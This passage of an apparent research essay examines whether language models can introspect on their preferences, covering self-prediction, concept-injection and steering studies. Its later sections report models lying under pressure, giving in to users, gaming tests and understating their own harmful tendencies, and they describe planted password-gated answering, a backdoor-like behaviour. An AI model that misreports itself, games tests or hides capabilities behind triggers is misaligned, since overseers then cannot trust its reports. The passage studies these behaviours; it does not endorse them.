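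They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same examples. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close this gap. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so Llama's advantage did not come from being the better model.

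The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without telling it about the change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is useful evidence that the model was not just repeating a memorised description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report that the second letter is "u". This is very close to one of Gordon's ascent routines, and the model does not need to find a state labelled "I am going to say Fuji". Someone who thinks self-knowledge is inferential could also say the result supports their view, since the model draws a conclusion from its own internal output, as Carruthers thinks people do with inner speech.

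If a model found out what it prefers by simulation, it would be answering something like Shimamura's question about what one will do, rather than Byrne's about what is desirable. It would correctly report that it would take the money even if it judged that doing so was wrong.

Simulation also explains where the method failed. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, presumably because they can't simulate a whole story before giving the first word of an answer. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user challenged it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

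Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models that had no special training in self-prediction and controlled for how similar the models were. According to Atkinson and colleagues, similarity explained most of the apparent advantage of asking a model about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Training made them more accurate, but tests of transfer between models suggested that they had learned to predict behaviour rather than gained special access to its causes. Binder's result still stands for short answers after training, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary model knows what it wants.

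### Noticing an inserted concept

The experiments that come closest to testing for an inner sense add concepts to a model's internal activity and don't involve preferences it has learned. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a Claude model's activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for that word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything.

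Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its reports. The model also reported the injection before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied that there was any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

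Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If they had also inserted the pattern for bread into its earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activity to decide whether an output was its own. That sounds like inner sense, although the pattern might instead have made "bread" seem a sensible thing to say at that point.

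Researchers have since reproduced the basic effect in open models, including a Qwen model in *Latent Introspection* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a little extra training let a model detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in that training. Researchers now disagree about what the models detect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models merely notice that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's internal activity unchanged but used a prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not tell the two cases apart. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*,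 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that, in the open models they tested, noticing an injection did not depend on recognising the concept.

A detector like that would be little help with desire because, like the feelings that Nichols and Stich discussed, it might reveal that a model wants something but not what it wants. The criticism also doesn't apply to the transparency method. Singh and colleagues mention Byrne's account as one on which self-knowledge is indirect, and they argue only against the stronger claim that models can inspect their own hidden states.

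### Training judgement and choice in opposite directions

In most of these experiments, a model would give the same report whether it judged the trained option better or detected its own preference. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need a model whose judgments and preferences differ. They could train a model to judge high ceilings better when asked which condo is better, but to choose low ceilings when it has to pick one, and then ask what kind of ceiling it wants. Such a model would resemble the saleswoman who judges giving to be good but has no inclination to give.

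To test for inference, one could add a third piece of evidence, a false record of the model's past choices placed in the conversation before the question. This resembles the way experimenters misled people about which face they had chosen. Suppose the trained weight for ceiling height is +80 in the model's judgements and −60 in its choices, and the false record shows choices that ignore ceilings.

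| Reported weight for high ceilings | What the model is probably doing |
|---|---|
| Near +80 | Reporting what it judges desirable |
| Near −60 | Detecting what drives its choices, or simulating a choice |
| Near 0 | Inferring its preference from the record |

Exactly opposite weights would not be the best design. If a report is a mixture, equal to *a* times the judgement weight *v* plus *b* times the choice weight *c*, and *c* is always −*v*, then

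> *av* + *bc* = (*a* − *b*)*v*.

The reports would show only the difference between *a* and *b*, so a model that relied equally on both would look like one that relied on neither. If the researchers drew the two sets of weights independently, as Plunkett's group drew its weights at random, they could estimate *a* and *b* separately.

The wording of the questions would need care too. "Which do you want?" resembles "Which do you choose?" more than "Which is better?", so a model's report might match its choices merely because the questions sound alike. The researchers would have to vary the wording in training and confirm that the model kept both its judgements and its choices. Keeping both may be difficult. Gilg and colleagues interpret the pattern that controls a model's choices as a representation of how favourable an option is to it. If a model's judgements about which condo is better depend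 on the same representation, training either the judgements or the choices may change the other. If the researchers couldn't separate them, that would support the desirability rule, which requires judgement and desire to stay together.

No published study seems to have trained a model's judgements to differ from its choices and then asked the model what it wants. The closest is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which altered four models' internal activity without training them. The models played two gambling games, one turning over cards and the other pumping up a balloon that might burst, and separately answered two questionnaires. The researchers extracted some patterns of activity from the models' own choices in the games and others from descriptions of bold or cautious people.

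Patterns from the models' own choices changed their play in all 16 tests but had little effect on their questionnaire answers. Patterns from the descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none. When the researchers combined one pattern of each kind and pointed them in opposite directions, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the other in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

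If the models had a detector that read whatever caused them to play as they did, changing that cause should have changed their reports. The result is therefore evidence against inner sense for these models, but not a refutation. A pattern taken from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may represent something as narrow as "turn over more cards". A questionnaire about investing and dangerous sports would give a model little chance to report that.

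The result doesn't favour the transparency method either, since nobody asked the models whether taking risks was desirable. They may have answered as the kind of character the pattern suggested. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) supports this possibility. Training a model on statements about what it is, even statements that mentioned no goals, changed the preferences it reported about being modified or replaced. The study did not test whether the model's behaviour also changed.

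This seems to conflict with the models that learned to gamble and then always described themselves as risk-seeking. The difference may come from how researchers produced the preference. Training on many varied bets could change both a model's choices and its representation of itself, whereas a pattern learned from a single game changes only how it plays. The question "risk or safety?" also resembles a bet much more than a personality questionnaire does.

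### Goals that nobody planted

Developers mostly want to know about goals that training produced by accident. Wang and colleagues found examples of these. The models they studied avoided tedious work and preferred tasks that resembled what they wrote when given no direction. The training objectives don't explain these preferences, and nobody had listed them in advance.

Success with planted preferences is a poor guide to such cases. Researchers who plant a preference know what to ask about. They can ask "Do you prefer risk or safety?", which includes the right answer, whereas someone looking for an unknown goal has to ask "What do you want?" and hope the goal comes up. Planted preferences are also simple, and the model learns them from many clear examples, while an accidental goal may come from rewards that never illustrated it so plainly. Atkinson's models also show that the same choices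 can come with good or useless reports, depending on where in the network the preference ended up, and nobody controls that location for a goal they didn't intend.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models on behaviour that no experimenter had deliberately trained into them, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure and gaming a test. They asked 12 models, some of them recent, to predict how often they would behave in these ways in different situations. They then compared these predictions with ones that did not depend on self-knowledge.

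| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

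Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general, even though the models had individual tendencies to report. On some of the tests, they differed greatly in which situations led them to misbehave. The largest models did no better at identifying their own tendencies. The only reliable effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

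One would expect this from a model that reasoned from what is desirable, but also from one trained to deny misbehaviour or simply trained on a lot of text about AI assistants.

*The Quine Test* (2026) compared planted and unplanted preferences more directly. A model wrote a description of itself, and another model read it and made 110 choices. The description led the second model to make much the same choices as the first when researchers had installed the first model's preferences with an explicit policy, but it did not reliably help when the preferences were the model's own. The comparison does not show why, though a policy already put into words may be easier to describe.

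Plunkett's group has the most encouraging result for preferences that weren't planted by training. Training models to report planted weights also improved their reports about characters who weren't in that training, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation for GPT-4o rose from 0.46 to 0.71. But a model's ideas about Jean Valjean can shape both its choice and its report, and the study compared GPT-4o with itself before training. Showing that GPT-4o had learned something about itself would require a test like Blandfort and Pawar's, in which another model predicts the same choices.

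Some researchers hope to use planted behaviours as practice for detecting accidental goals. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on trained across many models, each with a different known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. The add-on learns to make each model describe its behaviour. The researchers then try it on models left out of the training, which tests whether the skill carries over to a new planted behaviour. To test it on an accidental goal, they would first have to find one by other means, but the add-on would be most useful for goals those means had missed.
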